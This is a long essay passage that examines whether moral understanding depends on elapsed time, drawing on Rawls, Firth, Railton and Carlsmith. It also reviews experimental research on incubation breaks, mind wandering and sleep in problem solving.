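The best-known method of this kind is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start from considered judgements, the moral judgements we have most reason to trust, and look for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise one or the other, going back and forth until they fit.

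The thinker might begin with the judgement that it would be wrong to force the parent to move, and explain it with the principle that adults decide where they live. But the parent has twice left the gas on, and a family lives upstairs. Most people would not let an adult go on endangering the neighbours, so the principle needs an exception for serious risk to others. That exception seems to permit forcing the move, so the thinker reconsiders the first judgement and asks whether it was about force or about where the parent lives. If a gas cut-off valve would remove the danger, the exception no longer applies and the first judgement can stand. In the more demanding version of the method, now called wide reflective equilibrium, the thinker also considers rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. Rawls didn't regard the result as final, since a new case can always give reason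 to revise it.

Rawls excludes from our considered judgements those we make hesitantly or with little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain one way or the other. The person judging should also have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision. None of these conditions specifies a length of time, though meeting some of them may take time. For example, a month might calm a frightened son or daughter, but a parent's care-home fees would still come out of their inheritance.

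Rawls's earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), was stricter. It also required a careful inquiry into the facts and a fair chance for everyone concerned to state their side. The judgement had to be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places had reached the same one in similar cases. This stability condition is the closest he came to a requirement about time, and other people can satisfy it for the thinker.

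Rawls's test of who counts as a competent judge gives more support to the view that moral understanding is formed by living. Such a judge must have a sympathetic knowledge of human interests, gained where possible by experiencing the relevant goods in their own life. Since nobody can experience everything, Rawls also counted the ability to appreciate unfamiliar interests through imagination. So even on this account, weighing reasons isn't enough, because people need some experience of life to appreciate what the reasons are about.

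Other philosophers removed the human limits altogether. Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), analysed moral claims in terms of how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no personal stake or passions that would sway the verdict, and is consistent. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), applied a similar idea to a person's own good, which he defined as what a fully and vividly informed version of that person, making no errors in reasoning, would want for the person as they actually are. Both accounts require full information and freedom from error, but neither includes a requirement to think for any length of time, and Firth's observer would not need to.

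David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), questioned whether anyone could be fully informed in this way. Some facts about what a life is like may be available only to someone who lives it, as Paul later argued about parenthood. An adviser would then have to live through many possible lives, and remembering one could change how they experience the next. Someone who remembers a worldly life, for example, can't experience a sheltered one as the person living it does. Wiping the adviser's memory between lives would solve this but make the lives hard to compare afterwards. So the reasons view has its own problem with experience, which giving the adviser more time wouldn't solve.

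### No natural place to stop idealizing

Joe Carlsmith pursues such doubts further in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He examines the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. Something like this had been his best guess about the nature of value, but he finds it hard to say which idealized version should count.

Requiring full information may not be neutral, because a person could acquire the information in many different orders, and the order may affect what they end up valuing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on them too. Should their idealized self read it? The change looks like brainwashing to the altruist beforehand but would feel like insight afterwards. If the idealized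 self's attitudes are what make things valuable, no independent truth could settle which it is.

Letting the person choose the procedure may not work, because their present preferences about procedures may conflict or be mistaken. Appealing to the preferences they would have after idealization is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what those are. Adding time doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith considers defining a person's values as whatever ten copies of them would want after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies checking every step for another thousand years. He then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

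He allows that different procedures may converge on similar values, or at least agree in rejecting the worst options. But he thinks people have to decide for themselves which of their hypothetical selves to trust, and that this decision partly creates their values instead of discovering them.

The lived view faces similar difficulties, because a life is also one path among many. M's view of D would probably have developed differently if she had fallen ill before the wedding instead of after it, or made different friends, and nobody chose the order of events as the best one for understanding people. The difficulties are most serious for those who define value by the outcome of reflection. Someone who thinks there is already a truth about what to do for the parent can treat reflection as a fallible way of finding it, and judge a quick or slow method by how often it succeeds.

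### Time as a cause and time as a part

Aristotle gives time two different roles without pointing out the difference. He says that one swallow does not make a spring, and that one day or a short time does not make a person happy, because happiness requires a complete life. Length is part of what he means by happiness, so no arrangement could make a short time enough. When he says that length of time gives experience, he is describing how people acquire it. Time is then a cause of practical wisdom, and the same wisdom could in principle come sooner under different conditions, as dough rises faster in a warmer kitchen.

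Only the first kind of role, which philosophers call constitutive, would make moral understanding impossible, in principle, to speed up. Two people might notice the same details, care about the same things, give the same explanations and judge new cases equally well, though one took thirty years to get there and the other thirty days. If they understand equally well, time was only a cause of their understanding. On Hills's account they do, because they have the same abilities. They also do on Sliwa's account, which defends first-hand experience as important for achieving moral understanding, and so as part of how people reach it.

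Murdoch gives more support to the view that they differ. On Mac Cumhaill's reading, a person's concept of courage gets its structure only over their life, as they revisit past events and people and describe them afresh. The thirty-day learner has no such past to revisit, so perhaps they can't have the same concept, even if they use the word in all the same cases.

This would make a real history part of understanding, though not necessarily a long one. Someone who spends a month nursing the dying may revise more of their ideas about courage than a neighbour does in ten quiet years. Calendar time can't be what matters either. According to relativity, an astronaut who travelled fast enough could come home one year older to find that ten years had passed on Earth, but nobody would credit her with ten years of moral growth. At most, understanding would require a certain amount of living, with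 its changes in a workable order.

The example of Callard's student suggests another way time could be essential. If a pill gave someone else the same love of music overnight, she would hear everything the student hears, but she would not have made herself able to hear it. If we admire the student for having done so, we are admiring an achievement, which includes the effort and the months it took. The same is true of keeping a difficult promise for ten years. But the two listeners could still understand the same things about music.

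So the case for making duration a part of moral understanding is fairly weak, at least if understanding means being able to explain and to judge new cases. Duration could still help cause understanding, and that may matter just as much in practice. Aristotle remarks that beginners in a science can string its phrases together without yet knowing it, because it has to become part of them, "and that takes time". Even if a quicker way to absorb an idea, or to get over jealousy of a daughter-in-law, is possible in principle, that helps little if nobody has found one. Whether proposals to speed up reflection with AI would work therefore depends on ordinary facts about what happens to people during a delay, and how soon it happens.

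Experiments can investigate those facts, such as whether moral judgements change after a delay, but they could not show that time is part of understanding. If people who waited explained or judged better than people who didn't, that would be evidence of an effect of waiting. If the two groups performed identically, a determined follower of Murdoch could still say that only those who had waited really understood.

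## Does a waking break help more than the same amount of work?

On average, people who take a waking break from a problem do slightly better than people who work on it for the same length of time without stopping. Psychologists have found this many times, though some recent experiments did not reproduce it, and the cause is less well established.

### The size of the effect

Two meta-analyses found similar average benefits from incubation. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) pooled 117 studies and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled 195 results from 52 studies of creative tasks and found an average benefit of 0.393 standard deviations. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.253 to 0.533, which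 includes the earlier figure.

Assume that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. A randomly chosen person who took a break would then do better than a randomly chosen person who kept working about 58% of the time at d = 0.29, and about 61% of the time at d = 0.393. If the break had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

The benefit depends on the task. Sio and Ormerod's review found that breaks helped more with divergent tasks, such as listing uses for a brick, than with insight problems based on words or pictures. Gilhooly and colleagues put the average effect size for divergent tasks in that review at 0.65, which would give someone who took a break about a 68% chance of doing better than someone who didn't. On the care-home question, a break might therefore help more with thinking of new options than with choosing between existing ones, if these results carry over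 to such questions at all.

The two reviews disagree about whether it matters how demanding the filler task is. Sio and Ormerod found that demanding fillers reduced the benefit of a break, and that on word puzzles an easy filler worked better than rest. Liu and colleagues found that mental load made no difference. Yuan and Shen propose an explanation for Sio and Ormerod's pattern: an easy task leaves room for both conscious and unconscious processing, while rest leaves people thinking consciously and a hard task uses up the resources that conscious thought needs. If Liu and colleagues are right, there is no pattern to explain. They did find that the type of cue mattered, but they call the effect with misleading cues "stronger and more negative" while taking it as a sign that breaks encourage unconventional thinking, so it is hard to count the result for or against any theory.

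Publication bias may have inflated both averages, because researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that worked. Dodds and colleagues counted 39 experiments on incubation up to the early 2000s. Of these, 26 found an effect, 3 found one only in some participants, and 10 found none, so at least some failures were published. But if the true effect is 0.29, an experiment with 30 people in each group should get a statistically significant result only about one time in five. To succeed two times in three, as these experiments did, researchers would need nearly 140 people in each group. This suggests that some failures went unpublished and that the true average is lower than the published one. It doesn't prove it, because some of the experiments had more sensitive designs or used tasks on which breaks help more.

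### Tests of hidden thinking

If the mind keeps working on a problem unconsciously, a break should help even when it comes before any conscious work. Gilhooly and colleagues tested this with 184 students, who each spent seven minutes listing unusual uses for a brick. Some took a four-minute break after five minutes of work, some took it right after the instructions, and the rest had no break. Students who had a break spent it solving anagrams or mentally rotating shapes. The table shows the average number of uses each group listed.

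| Break | Filler task | First 5 minutes | Last 2 minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls for a later break) | None | 7.90 | 1.85 | 9.75 |
| After 5 minutes | Anagrams | 8.59 | 2.21 | 10.80 |
| After 5 minutes | Rotation | 9.60 | 2.76 | 12.36 |
| None (controls for an immediate break) | None | 8.67 | 1.50 | 10.17 |
| Before starting | Anagrams | 11.23 | 3.03 | 14.26 |
| Before starting | Rotation | 11.54 | 2.83 | 14.37 |

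Students who took the break before starting listed about four more uses than their controls. Students also circled the uses they had first thought of during the task. Those who took the break before starting circled about six or seven, and their controls circled fewer than four.

The totals overstate the effect of the later break. Students in those groups were already ahead of their controls after the first five minutes, before any break. About two-thirds of their final lead arose in that period and can only reflect chance differences between the groups. After the break they were still significantly ahead, but by less than one extra use.

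Gilhooly and colleagues also found no sign that students had been thinking about the brick task during the break. These students did no worse at the filler task than others who did it on its own, and in one comparison they attempted more anagrams. Students who did well on the filler task did not do worse on the brick task afterwards. In a later experiment by the same group, students again did no worse at the filler task.

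These checks could detect someone who spent half the break thinking of uses for a brick, but probably not someone who spent ten seconds doing so. The students solved only about four rotation problems in four minutes, so a brief lapse would hardly change the average. Yet such a lapse could produce two of the four extra uses, if someone thought of a doorstop and a paperweight while turning to the first anagram.

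If students were working unconsciously on a verbal task, rotation should also have helped more than anagrams, but the difference was not significant. Gilhooly reports that a 2013 follow-up did find the expected pattern: a spatial break helped more with listing uses, and a verbal break helped more with mentally combining shapes. This is the best evidence for unconscious work on creative tasks, because a theory based on forgetting predicts the opposite. But the same laboratory had not found the pattern a year earlier.

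A 2008 experiment by Zhong, Dijksterhuis and Galinsky gave a more ambiguous result. A break before starting didn't help people solve more puzzles that ask for a word linking three others, but the answers to the ones they failed seemed to be more active in memory. The break may have had an effect outside awareness without producing a solution.

In *On Making the Right Choice* (2006), Ap Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues had people read about four imaginary cars, one of which had more good features than the others. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others spent that time solving anagrams. When each car had twelve features, the anagram group chose the best car more often.

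This is a harder test than the usual incubation experiment because both groups had the same elapsed time, but the distracted group spent less of it working and was still expected to choose better.

Several other laboratories could not reproduce the finding. A meta-analysis by Strick and colleagues nevertheless supported the claim, with an average advantage of g = 0.224 across 92 studies, or about a 56% chance that a distracted person does better. The advantage was larger when people had more options or less time to read about them. It was also larger after shorter breaks, which is odd if unconscious thought needs time to weigh the options.

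Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) combined a new meta-analysis with a replication. In the meta-analysis, the advantage of distraction over deliberation appeared only in studies too small to test it reliably. They then tested 399 people under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable and found no advantage. A large, well-designed experiment deserves more weight than an average of many small ones, because small studies are more likely to be published when chance has exaggerated their results. So there is little reason to expect solving anagrams to improve a difficult choice more than thinking about it would.

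This doesn't rule out the weaker idea that activity spreads through memory while people list uses for a brick. But the evidence is weakest for the kind of unconscious work that would help most with moral questions, which is weighing the considerations.

### Tests of a fresh start

In an experiment that Gilhooly describes, Smith and Blankenship tested whether people forget wrong ideas during a break. They gave people word problems with either helpful or misleading cues. After failing, people took breaks of different lengths, then tried to recall the cue and solve the problem. Those who had seen misleading cues were more likely to succeed if they had forgotten them, and they forgot more after longer breaks.

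The forgetting-fixation theory predicts this result. But the experimenters supplied the wrong ideas, so we can't infer from it how often people get stuck this way on everyday problems.

Segal's results support the idea that a break helps simply by shifting attention. A break helped people with his puzzle about the parallelogram and the square, but 12 minutes helped no more than 4, and doing a crossword helped as much as reading newspapers. If people had been gradually forgetting the wrong approach, the longer break should have helped more, although they may have forgotten enough of it in the first four minutes.

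On both accounts, people should benefit more from a break once they have had time to get stuck. Silveira's experiments with the 15-cent chain puzzle fit this prediction. Everyone worked for 35 minutes in total, and some people had a break after either 3 or 13 minutes. In her first experiment, 61% of those who took a break solved the puzzle, against 47% of those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. People did better if the break came after 13 minutes than after 3. So in a second experiment, Silveira gave the break after 13 minutes and made it three and a half hours long. This time 81% solved the puzzle with a break and 38% without one.

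Sio and Ormerod also found larger effects after longer periods of preparation. Poincaré would have expected this too, since he thought unconscious work started only after days of effort, so the finding doesn't show which theory is right. It seems to conflict with the brick experiment, where an immediate break worked best, but the difference between the tasks may explain this. Most people stay stuck on the chain puzzle until they drop the obvious method, while someone who has thought of using a brick as a doorstop can go on to the next use.

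In a 1989 experiment by Kaplan, brainstorming helped people abandon a familiar method even without a break. They had to measure out amounts of water using three jars. One formula solved all nine problems, but the last four also had a simpler solution. People who brainstormed about possible methods for two minutes before each problem were less likely to keep using the formula than people who started right away. A break helped further, as those who brainstormed and also did word puzzles after the fifth problem were the least likely to keep using it.

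Another of Kaplan's experiments tested something like Wallas's advice to leave several problems unfinished and move between them. Participants had ten minutes for each of five problems, one of which was to think of consequences of an imaginary event, such as everyone suddenly losing the ability to read and write. Those who finished this task before starting the others produced 15.7 ideas on average, while those who left it and came back later produced 20.4. Both groups worked for 50 minutes in total, so the break added no time. Someone with several moral questions to settle might get the same benefit by switching between them in a single day.

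### Whether mind wandering helps

Sio and Ormerod's finding about easy fillers led some researchers to suspect that breaks work because people's minds wander. In *Inspired by Distraction* (2012), Baird, Smallwood and colleagues asked 145 students to list unusual uses for everyday objects. Before trying again, the students either had no break or spent 12 minutes resting, doing a demanding memory task or doing an easy task. Only the group given the easy task improved much, by about 40%, and only on objects they had already worked on.

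The mind-wandering explanation fits these results imperfectly. Teng and Lien (2022) point out in *Propensity or diversity?* that the students who did the easy task reported more mind wandering than those who did the hard one, but no more than those who rested. If mind wandering were enough to cause the improvement, the resting students should have improved too. Baird and colleagues also didn't check whether the students whose minds wandered most improved most.

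Smeekens and Kane later ran three experiments to check, and found no such relationship. Murray, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, then ran two larger ones, with 443 people in the final analysis. In the easy version of the filler task, participants saw a series of digits and had to say whether each red one was odd or even. In the hard version, they had to remember the digit that had appeared two places before the red one. The experimenters occasionally interrupted to ask participants what they were thinking about.

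In the first experiment, people spent 15 minutes on the filler before listing uses for a brick. Their minds were wandering at 39% of the interruptions in the easy version and 18% in the hard version. Raters scored their ideas for creativity from 1 to 5, and the two groups averaged 2.53 and 2.48, a difference easily explained by chance. The second experiment was closer to the original, because people listed uses for a marble or a balloon both before and after the filler. The easy version again produced far more mind wandering, 44% against 13%, but the final scores were 2.48 and 2.51. This is good evidence that ordinary mind wandering doesn't make people better at such tasks. Everyone in both experiments had a break, so the results aren't evidence against breaks in general.

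Two other experiments included a group that worked without a break. Steindorf and colleagues compared this group with three groups that did an easy filler task, and found no difference in improvement. Teng and Lien compared 31 people who had no break with 29 who did an easy task and 30 who practised focusing on their breath. The easy task again didn't help. The breathing group did better than the no-break group only on the number of different types of use they listed, although Teng and Lien had chosen the exercise partly because they expected it to reduce mind wandering. Both studies were small, but neither found a benefit from the easy filler task on the type of test where the meta-analysis found the largest benefit.

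Newer studies have not settled the dispute. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation in Divergent and Convergent Creative Thinking*, gave 85 people an easy filler task of about 15 minutes. The participants listed more uses for objects afterwards, especially objects they had already tried, but those whose minds wandered more did not improve more. On puzzles with three linked words, people who noticed their minds wandering improved more (a correlation of 0.39), but only on the easiest puzzles they had seen before. There were only two such puzzles, and the researchers tested many correlations, so this result may be a fluke. The study also had no group that kept working, so we can't tell how much of the overall improvement came from practice.

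McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025), in *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance in a writing task*, compared types of break during story writing and found a more favourable result. People whose minds wandered more during the break improved their writing more. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky finding afterwards.

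Writing a story is also closer to a real creative project than listing uses for a brick. But a correlation can't show that mind wandering caused the improvement, since people who daydream a lot may be better at developing stories. And a writer whose mind wanders from a dull task may well start thinking about the characters, which would be intermittent conscious work.

### Learning that appears only after later events

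Schoolchildren who discuss why some things float and others sink can come to understand the subject better, but the improvement may appear only after they have stopped discussing it. Howe, McWilliam and Cross (2005), in *Chance Favours Only the Prepared Mind*, asked whether this delay was a case of incubation and, if so, what was happening during it.

Howe and colleagues' results indicated that the discussion had prepared the children to use relevant events that happened afterwards. The researchers found no evidence for two other explanations. One was set-breaking, in which a fixed wrong idea, such as that heavy things sink, would have faded once the children stopped talking about it. The other was private reflection, in which the children would have kept thinking on their own about what the others had said.

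Suppose a girl is sure that heavy things sink, and a classmate objects that tree trunks float. She can't answer him, but she doesn't change her mind, and she would give the same answers as before on a test that afternoon. A week later she drops a small key into a pond and sees it sink beside a floating log. She has seen things like this before without thinking about them, but now she has a question they help to answer, so she starts to wonder whether sinking depends on how heavy something is for its size.

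This resembles opportunistic assimilation, but a person stuck on a puzzle may need only one reminder, while a child who has to replace a mistaken theory may need several different events. The children's task in this research is also closer than a matchstick puzzle to gaining moral understanding, because they were learning to explain something.

If Howe and colleagues are right, the time between the discussion and the improvement mattered because of what the children experienced during it. A teacher might have shortened the delay by bringing in a tank of water, a log and a key the next morning. Showing the children the same objects before the discussion would probably have helped less, since children watch things float and sink for years without working out why.

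The person with the care-home question might learn in a similar way. On the first evening, their sister says that what matters is how the staff respond when a resident refuses something. The person's view doesn't change until they visit the home two weeks later and see a nurse give up on a bath and try again after lunch. Without the conversation, they might not have noticed this. But moral events are usually harder to interpret than floating logs. Another visitor might see the same nurse and think that the home neglects its residents.

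### Breaks of minutes and breaks of weeks

Most breaks in these experiments lasted between three minutes and half an hour, and most of the problems were ones nobody would think about again after leaving the laboratory. Murray and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs on problems people care about may take hours, days or even weeks. Only a few experiments have approximated those conditions.

In 1990, Frankel gave people 20 minutes to work on more realistic problems, such as how to reduce alcohol abuse among teenagers. Those who stopped halfway to do anagrams had no more ideas in their last ten minutes than those who worked straight through, but their ideas were more original. This is about as close as the research on waking breaks gets to a moral or social question, and Frankel measured how unusual the proposals were, not whether they would work.

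Olton allowed a longer break, of two hours, and gave chess players a difficult position that he expected them to enjoy working on. They could take the break whenever they wanted. Half of those who took it solved the problem, and so did half of those who worked continuously. But many of those who took the break came back early, and Olton didn't control what they did while they were away. If they liked the problem, they may have found it hard to stop thinking about it.

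The first incubation experiment on record, which Patrick published in 1938, also had the longest break. She asked participants to propose ways of studying how heredity and environment affect people. One group answered at once, while the other kept a diary of their ideas and answered two or three weeks later. Scientists rated the second group's proposals higher. But Patrick never told the diary group to stop working on the problem, so they may have done better only because they thought about it for longer.

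For *When the Muses Strike* (2019), Gable, Hopper and Schooler asked professional writers and physicists each day about their best idea. About a fifth of these ideas came while the person was doing something other than work and thinking about something else. The participants rated these ideas no more creative or important than the ones they had while working, but said these ideas more often got them past a point where they had been stuck. This fits the stories about Poincaré, and the participants reported their ideas the same day instead of 28 years later. But we don't know what they would have thought of if they had kept working.

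The delays in the two longer studies also included sleep, unlike a four-minute break. Patrick's diary group had at least fourteen nights' sleep before they handed in their proposals, and the writers and physicists slept between one day's report and the next. If the delay helped these people, some of the benefit may have come from sleep.

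## Does sleep add anything that waking time does not?

Sleep helps people remember what they have learned, but it is much less certain that it helps them solve problems they could not solve the evening before. Some experimenters have found large benefits and others none, and those who found benefits disagree about which part of sleep is responsible.

A sleeper passes through a series of stages several times a night. N1 is the drowsy start of sleep, N2 is light sleep, and N3 is deep sleep, also called slow-wave sleep after the large, slow waves in the brain's electrical activity. These three stages make up non-REM sleep. REM sleep, named for its rapid eye movements, usually follows them and has the most vivid dreams. Researchers tell the stages apart with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording from electrodes on the scalp.

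### How sleep might change a problem

Most theories start from consolidation, the process by which new memories become stable and connect with older knowledge. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) describes a model with two memory stores. The hippocampus, deep inside the brain, records the day's events. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, holds long-term knowledge and receives the new material later, mostly during sleep. Keeping the stores separate lets people learn something new without overwriting what they already know.

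The transfer seems to happen through replay. The pattern in which a rat's neurons fire while it learns a maze recurs in similar form while it sleeps. Vickrey and Lerner (2023) explain in *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* that replay runs faster than the original events, and that this may help the brain detect what tends to follow what. Suppose a parent with dementia has been upset on four evenings, each time about an hour after a phone call. While the son or daughter sleeps, replay would bring the call and the distress closer together in time. It would also repeat the details shared by all four evenings four times, and each differing detail only once. The son or daughter might then notice the pattern more easily the next morning.

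In their 2018 BiOtA model, Lewis, Knoblich and Poe proposed that replay during non-REM sleep builds up a general outline of what several memories share. During the REM sleep that follows, they suggested, the brain reactivates memories together and forms new links between them. *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (Bieth, Decat and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why REM sleep might be suited to forming these links. Levels of acetylcholine, which helps connections between neurons to change, are high. Bursts of activity may also spread to scattered parts of the cortex and set off unusual combinations of ideas. In one experiment, people just woken from REM sleep responded faster to a word after a weakly related one ("thief", then "wrong") than after a strongly related one ("hot", then "cold"). This process would resemble the unconscious work that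 Gilhooly describes, in which activity spreads from idea to idea, but it would reach more distant ideas.

Sleep might also help by weakening memories. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, cite evidence that synapses, the connections between neurons, can become weaker overall during sleep. They compare this to regularisation, a technique that shrinks the strengths of connections in an artificial neural network towards zero during training. This makes the network less likely to memorise accidental details of its examples and more likely to learn the general pattern. In a sleeper, weak connections that record chance details might similarly disappear. A general weakening might also help the person forget a fixation on a method learned the day before, leaving them with a "clean slate". Löwe and colleagues call the idea speculative, and point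 out that nobody has established whether synapses weaken during non-REM sleep.

These mechanisms could all operate in the same night, but they should produce the answer at different times. If the sleeping brain forms the connection that solves the problem, people should know the answer when they wake up or as soon as they look at the problem again. If sleep only weakens the old method, they still have to find the new one while awake.

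### A hidden rule in strings of digits

Much of the evidence that sleep helps comes from the number reduction task. Participants see a string of eight digits, all of them 1s, 4s or 9s, and have to reduce it to a final answer. They begin by comparing the first two digits. If the two are the same, the result is that digit. If they differ, the result is whichever of 1, 4 and 9 is missing from the pair. Participants then compare each result with the next digit in the string. For the string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4, the steps are:

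| Step | Compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 and 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 and 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 and 4 | 9 |

The final answer is 9. The experimenters don't mention that the last three results are always the previous three in reverse (here, 9, 1, 4 and then 4, 1, 9). The seventh result is therefore the same as the second, so anyone who notices the pattern can stop after two steps.

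In *Sleep inspires insight* (2004), Wagner and colleagues gave people 90 strings, waited eight hours and then gave them up to 300 more. Verleger, who worked on the experiment, and his colleagues report the results in the 2013 review. Of the 22 people who slept during the eight hours, 13 found the rule, compared with 5 of the 22 who stayed awake all night and 5 of the 22 who were awake during the day.

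The researchers also tested two groups of 20 who did both parts of the task without a gap, one in the evening and the other in the morning after a night's sleep. Five people in each group found the rule. Tiredness is therefore an unlikely explanation, because the morning group was as rested as the people who slept between sessions but did no better than people who had been up all night. Sleep apparently helped only if it came after people had first tried the task.

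In a follow-up experiment without any gap, Verleger and colleagues found that 6 of 26 people discovered the rule. These six people's EEG responses differed from everyone else's in the first block of trials, long before they discovered it. So perhaps a fifth of people approach the task in a way that leads them to the rule, with or without sleep. In groups of about 20, chance could easily put three such people in one group and seven in another. Chance would not normally produce the 13 who found the rule in Wagner and colleagues' sleep group, but the true benefit of sleep could be a good deal smaller than they found.

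Later results with the task have been weaker. Vickrey and Lerner held the two sessions twelve hours apart, and participants slept at home. Of the 22 people who slept in silence, 4 could describe the rule, compared with none of the 25 who spent the day awake. This was only a trend. If sleep had no effect, there would be a 9% probability of a difference at least that large in the expected direction. A third group slept with pink noise, a steady sound that is strongest at low frequencies, which Vickrey and Lerner expected to help. Only 1 person in 25 found the rule, although this group slept at least as long as the one that slept in silence.

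Some of these participants started using the shortcut without being able to describe the rule. With them included, 8 of 22 participants used it after silent sleep, 4 of 25 after staying awake and 3 of 25 after sleep with noise, and those differences could also be due to chance. Vickrey and Lerner suspect that the noise reduced insight by shortening the first period of N1, and that sleeping at home made insights rarer in every group.

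Schönauer and colleagues mention two other disappointing results in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*. One team found that sleep helped young adults discover the rule but not older ones, and Wagner's own group found a lower success rate after sleep in a later study. They add that none of these researchers, including those who ran the original experiment, reported taking steps to keep their expectations from influencing participants. This matters because a slight hint that there is something to find could be enough to start someone looking for it.

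### Which stage of sleep?

Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, tested whether a few moments of N1 were enough. They gave 103 people the number reduction task, then a 20-minute break in a dark room. Participants reclined with their eyes closed, holding a lightweight object in one hand. Thomas Edison supposedly napped this way so that the object would drop as he dozed off and wake him before he slept deeply.

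Löwe and colleagues tried to repeat the finding with a different task. Their participants watched clouds of moving dots and learned from feedback which of two buttons to press. At first the right button depended only on the direction of movement, which was often hard to see. Then, without any announcement, the dots' colour began to indicate the right button too. Participants saw 50 clouds with this new rule, took a 20-minute break like the one in the earlier experiment, and then continued the task. Anyone who noticed the rule suddenly became much more accurate on the hardest trials.

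Both teams left out people who had found the rule before the break. They grouped the rest by the deepest sleep they reached and counted how many found the rule afterwards.

| State during the break | Lacaux and colleagues (digits) | Löwe and colleagues (dots) |
|---|---|---|
| Awake throughout | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 only | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| N2 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

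The two experiments contradict each other about N2. Löwe and colleagues preregistered the predictions that N1 would help and that N2 would be worse than N1, and found support for neither. The benefit of N2 over staying awake emerged from an exploratory analysis, and would not have been statistically significant if 23 of the 28 people in the N2 group had found the rule instead of 24.

Lacaux and colleagues could not assign people to a stage of sleep, so those who stayed in N1 may have already differed from those who reached N2 or stayed awake, perhaps in how tired they were or how much the task was bothering them. The researchers found no differences between the groups in early performance, alertness or motivation, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out. It is also surprising that so little sleep could have such a large effect, since people in the N1 group spent an average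 of less than a minute and a half in that stage and were awake for most of the break.

Verleger and colleagues link insight to another stage, N3. They think N3 helps people who have already learned the pattern without realizing it, and who therefore respond faster to the predictable digits. Researchers have thus credited three different stages, using two fairly similar tasks. The results agree better if we ignore the stages. In the experiment with digits, 58% of those who slept (22 of 38) found the rule, against 31% of those who stayed awake. In the experiment with dots, 76% of those who slept (38 of 50) found it, against 56%, though that gap could be due to chance. Short naps may well help people find hidden rules, but nobody yet knows which part of the nap matters.

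It is also unclear whether people need to fall asleep. Lacaux and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten minutes of quiet rest in a dim room more than doubled the number of people who found a hidden rule, compared with ten minutes of activity. They suspect some of the resting participants briefly dozed off, but the experimenters had not checked. If waking rest also helps, sleep may help partly because it keeps out new information for a while.

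None of this evidence suggests that people wake up with the answer. In the experiment with digits, those who found the rule needed another 94 strings on average, and people who had slept took about as long as people who hadn't. This fits the idea that sleep weakens the old method better than the idea that it produces the solution. Sleep could also strengthen a faint memory of the pattern, which people notice only after more practice.

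### Puzzles that sleep did not help with

People searching for a hidden rule have already seen it at work many times, whereas people stuck on an ordinary puzzle have seen nothing of the answer. Schönauer and colleagues tested the second kind of problem with 77 people, who tried to solve three classic puzzles and explain ten filmed magic tricks, such as one in which a ketchup bottle vanishes from a bag.

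One group slept between the two attempts, one stayed awake and two had no gap. At the second attempt, the group that slept explained 19% of the remaining tricks, the group that stayed awake explained 22%, and the groups without a gap explained 20% and 21%. Sleep didn't help with the classic puzzles either, and it didn't make solutions more likely to come as a sudden insight.

The experiment could reliably detect a medium-sized benefit, but not a small one. Schönauer and colleagues calculate that they would have needed more than 750 people to detect effects as small as those they observed. The sleepers also averaged only about two hours of sleep, including ten minutes of REM. Participants had at most a minute for each classic puzzle before the gap, which may not be long enough to get properly stuck. An early break also helped less with Silveira's chain puzzle. A waking gap didn't help either,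 which suggests that the conditions may not have suited any kind of incubation.

Brodt and colleagues, from the same research group, published a second negative result that year. In *Incubation, not sleep, aids problem-solving*, they found that time away helped whether or not people slept.

Results are more mixed for puzzles in which people look for a word linking three others. Schönauer and colleagues describe one experiment in which sleep helped with hard puzzles but not easy ones. In another, people who reached REM sleep did better, but only on puzzles whose answers they had come across in a different task before sleeping. In a third, sleep helped people remember answers they had already found but not find new ones. In a video game experiment, people stuck on a level were more likely to get past it after a nap, but the published results do not include how well the two groups had been playing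 beforehand.

Bieth and colleagues tried to measure restructuring directly, instead of inferring it from whether people solved the problem. They gave 111 people a riddle that asked how Zoe could throw a stone that lands in the sky. The answer is that she is playing hopscotch, and French children call the last part of the diagram "the sky". Those who failed then spent a 90-minute break either napping or working on a jigsaw puzzle.

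Before and after the break, participants also rated how closely related each pair of 20 words connected with the riddle was. From the 190 ratings, the researchers drew a map of each person's associations, with more closely related words placed closer together. Ideas that are usually far apart became more closely connected in people who reached REM sleep than in people who stayed awake. Further analysis suggested that the ideas behind the obvious reading of the riddle also became relatively less central. The BiOtA model predicts this pattern, but it accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in how the maps changed.

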